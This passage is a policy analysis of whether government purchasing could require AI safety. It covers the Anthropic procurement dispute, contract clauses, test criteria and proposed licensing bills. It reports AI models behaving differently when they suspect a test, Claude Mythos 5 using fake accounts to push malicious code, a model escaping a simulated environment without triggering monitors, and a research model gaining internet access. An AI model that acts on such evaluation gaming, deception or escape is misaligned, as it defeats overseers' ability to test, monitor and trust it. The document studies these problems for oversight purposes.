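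The episode also showed how quickly agencies can drop a product. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. FedRAMP, in contrast, had found it too disruptive to refuse Microsoft's GCC High, which ran agencies' email and documents. Agencies could replace Claude with similar chatbots, and the order to drop it came from the president.

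Even so, the government did not cut ties with Anthropic completely. In April, after Lin temporarily blocked the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a powerful new model for finding and fixing security flaws. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the NSA and NASA had begun to use it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. The government was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

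AI developers stood to lose much more than one customer. Anthropic's agreement was worth $200 million, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mainly because defense contractors and related clients would leave. If a government can make its suppliers boycott a company, it has far more influence over that company's products than its own purchases would give it. Lin held, however, that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott.

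### Defense security rules and California's order

In section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to write physical security and cybersecurity requirements for contractors that develop or host AI for it. The requirements must address threats such as model theft, poisoned training data and dishonest employees, and they should build on existing programs such as CMMC.

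The section contains no test, but its subject, AI security, is easier to test than neutrality. An assessor can check who has access to a model's weights or whether a company keeps them encrypted. These checks would protect the model from theft and sabotage, but they would not show whether it behaves safely when its owner uses it. The plan to build on CMMC became less certain after the department suspended that program's outside assessments, and contractors might end up attesting to AI security themselves.

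California moved toward requiring more safeguards in March 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26. The order gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Companies seeking state contracts would explain how they prevent their products from spreading illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images, and guard against harmful bias and civil rights violations.

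The order did not set a testable criterion either. It asked for recommendations, and a certificate based on a company's description of its policies would have the same weakness as other attestations. State officials could also ask vendors to report how often their models produce illegal content under a standard set of attacks, but bias and civil rights would be harder to score.

Newsom's order also responded to the dispute in Washington by directing California's information security chief to review any federal decision to designate a company a supply-chain risk. If the state considers the designation improper, its agencies may keep buying from the company. A vendor that loses federal contracts because of its safeguards could therefore keep a large public customer. It could also face opposite demands from the two governments and might respond by selling each a different version of its model.

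## Could buyers require AI safety? The arguments tested against the record

By late 2026, GSA's contract clause gave agencies the right to test a language model, but nobody had told them which results should stop a purchase. Some researchers want buyers to go further and require evidence of safety before they buy.

### The case for using purchases

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues for governing AI partly through procurement, auditing, insurance and investors' due diligence. Many large companies hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks. If developers disclosed those risks in a standard form, customers could compare products, and the safer ones should sell better. A purchasing standard is also partly self-enforcing, since a supplier that fails to meet it loses the sale.

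The government could start without a new statute, because agencies already write their own contract terms. It could also move fairly quickly, since GSA took about seven months to get from the first draft of its AI clause to one in force. A single federal standard would spare developers from answering different questions for every agency. If contracts required outside testing, evaluators would have steady income and could hire more people.

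Some of the examples in *AI Governance through Markets* are weaker than its argument. The paper cites the Apollo program, whose strict requirements advanced aerospace technology, but NASA paid for that technology and was often its main customer. It also cites the 510(k) process, in which the maker of a medical device shows the Food and Drug Administration that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is a legal condition for selling to anyone, so it is closer to a licence than to a purchasing rule. Tomei and colleagues also present CMMC as a model, but the Defense Department has since suspended CMMC's requirement for outside assessments. They concede that compliance costs can keep competitors out, that AI procurement needs generally applicable safety metrics, and that market forces alone cannot protect the public.

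Other advocates want a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others in a September letter asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". A purchasing rule is stronger than a voluntary commitment but weaker than a law, because it binds only companies that want the government's business.

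### What federal business is worth

Tomei and colleagues cite the US military's annual budget of $916 billion as a sign of its influence over suppliers. AI developers get very little of that money. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Spread over two years, the full amount would give Anthropic about $100 million a year. Anthropic's sales were running at more than $5 billion a year that August, so the agreement could have supplied about 2% of its revenue at most, and the company has grown a lot since. OpenAI expected its sales to be running at over $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, so even the full $200 million in a single year would be about 1% of its revenue.

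Civilian agencies paid even less. Under GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates prices for the whole government, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for $1 in August 2025, and Google charged less than 50 cents. These figures understate federal spending, because agencies also get models through cloud companies and contractors, but actual spending would have to be many times higher for the government to be a major customer.

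A company that charges $1 presumably wants something other than revenue, such as government staff who are used to its product or a reference that impresses other customers. GSA can use those benefits as leverage, but a developer that finds a safety requirement too burdensome can give up a $1 sale with almost no loss of revenue.

A small customer can still change a product if the change is cheap. Most operating system vendors accepted C2 evaluation even though the government was a minority of their market, but few would pay for B2. An outside evaluation of a language model is probably closer in cost to C2. Even the highest cost that a cloud company reported for FedRAMP, repeated for several releases a year, would be small for a developer with billions in sales. Delay would cost far more, because a developer that held back a new model for three months for evaluation could lose customers to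 a rival. The government therefore probably has enough leverage to get models tested, but not enough to make developers wait long for the results.

The government would have more leverage if other buyers adopted its requirement, as happened with FIPS 140. But contractors and banks would have to find the test useful, or the government would need legal authority to impose it on them.

### What a test could establish

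Some properties of an AI product are nearly as easy to check as an encryption algorithm. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a principle such as human oversight into a contract clause. In its example, a government office buying case-handling software requires that staff can override every AI recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Future users test both features on realistic cases before the office accepts the software. Abbasi and colleagues based their method on earlier research and have not yet tested it on a real purchase, but it would be fairly clear whether a product met this requirement.

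Other properties are much harder to certify. The tests below are possible ones, not existing federal requirements.

| Property | How a buyer could test it | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot steal the model's weights | Inspect access controls and try to break in | How the model behaves |
| Staff can override the model's recommendations | Run realistic cases with future users | Whether busy staff ever do so |
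| The model refuses dangerous requests | Try a standard set of attacks | Attacks that nobody included |
| The model gives little help with biological weapons | Compare people's work with and without it | How much help is too much |
| The model does not act against its users' interests | Give it opportunities to do so in a simulation | Whether it acts differently outside tests |

The main thing missing from tests of biological weapons risk is a pass mark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the system card in which Anthropic reports the safety tests of its latest model. In one trial, teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees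 but wants to know what number would have crossed it. A contracting officer would need that number too, because a vendor could easily challenge a refusal based on someone's overall impression.

Tests of the last property in the table have a different problem: a model may recognize them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

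This figure does not show that suspecting a test made the model behave better. The suspicion was correct, because AISI was testing the model. If the model also raises the possibility of a test during ordinary work, it might behave the same way in both settings. A certificate is misleading only if suspicion changes the model's behavior and is more common in tests than in real use.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. If a certificate allowed an unsafe rate of 30%, the same model would pass or fail depending on how realistic the test looked. But the tasks that made the model suspect a test may have differed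 in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall. One model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct answer might be to refuse, but still did the dangerous task.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. A buyer could not tell from the 43% figure whether to trust the audit more or less.

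Even the people who run the tests can disagree about what a good result means. In an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of being tested.

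Evaluators can respond by choosing tests that models rarely recognize. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures this recognition by having models tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, but the ranking of models can change depending on which model produced the real-use transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. A federal criterion would therefore have to specify the method of measurement as well as the required score.

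Unlike most evaluators, agencies have real work to test with. The tax agency could run a new model on copies of last year's cases, which would look like ordinary work because they once were. This would show how the model handles routine cases, though probably not how it would respond to a rare chance to do serious harm.

Agencies could also rely less on tests before purchase and more on monitoring models in use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties it depends on were weakening faster than they had expected. In AISI's least protected simulated environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning. AISI had also turned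 off the product's safeguards, and the model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so an agency's risk in ordinary use should be much lower.

### Models the government never buys

A purchasing rule normally applies to products on sale, but some of the most serious concerns are about unreleased models. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the Internet. No agency was buying that model, so a certificate for released products would not have covered it.

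Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did this could use its strongest model every day without ever submitting it to a buyer's test.

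Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the view that internal use matters more. It concludes that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which have aims their developers did not intend, is less likely to come from customers' use than from the company's own. This is the company's assessment of itself, and it does not cover criminals who misuse a product on sale. A purchasing rule could do more about misuse by requiring safeguards in the product, if the developer also kept them in the version it sold to everyone else.

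Contracts can cover a supplier's own practices as well as its product, as CMMC and the software attestation form did. An AI contract could require a developer to have its internal models evaluated before staff use them widely, or to report when one gets out of a test environment. OpenAI says it already reviews models before they move from research to staff use, so it might accept a requirement to show those reviews to an outsider.

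But the more of a company's research a clause governs, the more it costs the company and the less it has to do with what the agency is buying. Developers would weigh that cost against their federal sales, which are small. A rule that covered only released models could even make matters worse by delaying releases without restricting internal use. Developers would then still be using their most capable systems while the public knew less about them.

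### A certificate for a product that keeps changing

Anthropic's August report assessed Mythos 5, and by mid-November the company had reached Mythos 5.2. If a developer released a major version every six weeks and an evaluation took twelve weeks, the certified version would always be two releases behind. Agencies could keep using the old version, as they did with validated copies of OpenSSL, but they would also keep any flaws the developer had since fixed.

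Defining a version is also hard. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A certificate for the model's weights would cover both products, even though Mythos will answer questions that Fable refuses. Along with the weights, the evaluator would have to record the filters, the standing instructions and the tools the model can use, all of which a developer can change without retraining the model.

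One answer is to approve a service continuously, as FedRAMP tries to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for staged deployment and repeated authorization. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour safety review before its own staff used it more widely. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored use. A longer review might have caught some of it, and the company acknowledged that it could not properly test the model's long-running work in a short time.

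Under this approach, a certificate would mean that the developer has a working process for testing changes, watching for problems and withdrawing a bad version. An assessor can check this process, and the certificate wouldn't expire with every release. However, Microsoft's email service was under continuous monitoring when hackers used the company's signing key in 2023. A good process makes someone more likely to notice a problem, but it doesn't show that the current version is safe.

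Abbasi and colleagues suggest letting the customer approve model updates and requiring stable behavior for critical functions. This might suit a benefits office, which has to treat similar cases alike, but it would work less well for a team defending a network, because attackers would be using the newest models.

### Could an agency refuse?

The cases of Claude and GCC High suggest that whether an agency refuses a product depends heavily on how easily it can replace it. An office that uses a chatbot to summarize documents can switch to another in an afternoon, but one that has spent a year building automated casework around a single model would have to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and retrain staff.

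The $1 deals may make this harder because they encouraged agencies to adopt products before anyone had set safety requirements for them. An agency that depends on a model will be reluctant to enforce a rule against it. OMB already tells agencies to avoid relying on one vendor. A stricter rule would require each important system to have a second model that staff have tested and can switch to.

A second supplier is no help if every model fails. This could easily happen with a demanding test, because developers use similar methods and their models may share the same weaknesses. Agencies would then have to stop using language models, or officials would have to give everyone waivers, which would soon make the requirement meaningless. Limits on use would be an easier penalty to enforce, because the government could apply them without shutting down an office. A model that failed a test of independent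 action could still draft letters for a person to check, but it would not be allowed to send payments.

### One requirement, followed through the chain

Suppose OMB barred agencies from using a major new version of a language model until an independent evaluator had tested it and GSA had accepted the results. To have any effect, the rule would have to be carried out at each step between policy and purchase.

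1. **Policy.** OMB could issue the rule in a memo and apply it to every agency at once. A later administration could withdraw it just as easily, as happened with the software attestation form.

2. **Criterion.** The rule needs a definition of "major". It could cover new weights, weaker safeguards, and new powers such as running code without supervision. GSA would also have to list the tests and the results that count as failure. It might begin with a few measurable ones, such as how often a model follows hostile instructions hidden in a document, and leave the broader question of whether a model is trustworthy to human judgment.

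3. **Evaluation.** The evaluator needs access to the model and a deadline. Six companies, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract and never receive a report.

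4. **Publication.** Agencies need to see bad results as well as good ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Under the OMB rule, developers could pay a fee to GSA, which would assign the evaluator and decide what to withhold for security reasons. This would also remove the incentive to shop for a lenient firm.

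5. **Contract.** GSA's clause already lets the government test models, so contracting officers would mainly need to add that a vendor may not switch an agency to a new version before GSA accepts it. Timing could cause trouble. If the old version stayed available for only 30 days, as in GSA's March draft, an eight-week evaluation would leave an agency without an approved version for about four weeks. The contract would have to keep the old version available until the evaluation ended.

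6. **Refusal.** When a version fails, GSA could limit it to low-risk work and give the developer a date for fixing it. An office outside the agency should approve any waiver and publish it, which the C2 policy did not require.

The rule would probably produce some improvements. FIPS 140 laboratories caught many flaws before sale, and independent evaluators would very likely find some in language models. Developers would have a reason to look for obvious faults before submitting a model, and their other customers would get the same corrected model. The rule would do much less about a model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test.

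A shortage of qualified evaluators is probably the biggest obstacle to requiring AI safety through government purchasing. The Orange Book program, NIAP, CMMC and FedRAMP all ran short of skilled staff, and AI companies would compete for the same people. GSA could first apply the rule to the few models that agencies use for high-impact work, then extend it as evaluators gained experience.

### Licensing, liability and insurance

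Congress could require the same evaluation by law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under discussion in December 2026, none of which had passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who evaluates | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
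| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

A licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would apply whether or not a developer sells to the government, so it would not depend on the government's leverage as a buyer. The SAFE AI Act would also reach internal models and let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. No purchasing office could realistically ask for that in exchange for a few million dollars in sales. But a licensing criterion would still be hard to write. An official who has to approve or block a model needs to know what counts as dangerous, and a mistake would affect every customer instead of only federal ones.

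Bills also take time and can change a great deal before they pass. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and the Republican who sponsored the original has not formally joined it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

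Liability makes developers pay for harm to other people, which purchase contracts usually don't cover. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A court can judge the harm after it happens, so nobody has to write a complete test in advance. But waiting until after the harm works poorly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. It can also be hard to show which model, user or instruction caused the damage.

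Insurance could turn that liability into a regular cost. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Tomei and colleagues point to insurance against cyberattacks, where lower premiums have encouraged some companies to improve their defenses. They acknowledge that insurers find AI systems hard to assess. Many products also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and models that have been on sale for only a few months have little loss history.

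Purchasing could help with the shortage of evidence and evaluators that affects all of these approaches. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both depend on independent organizations to examine models. If agencies paid for such examinations now, those organizations could hire staff and find out which tests work before a law made their verdicts binding.
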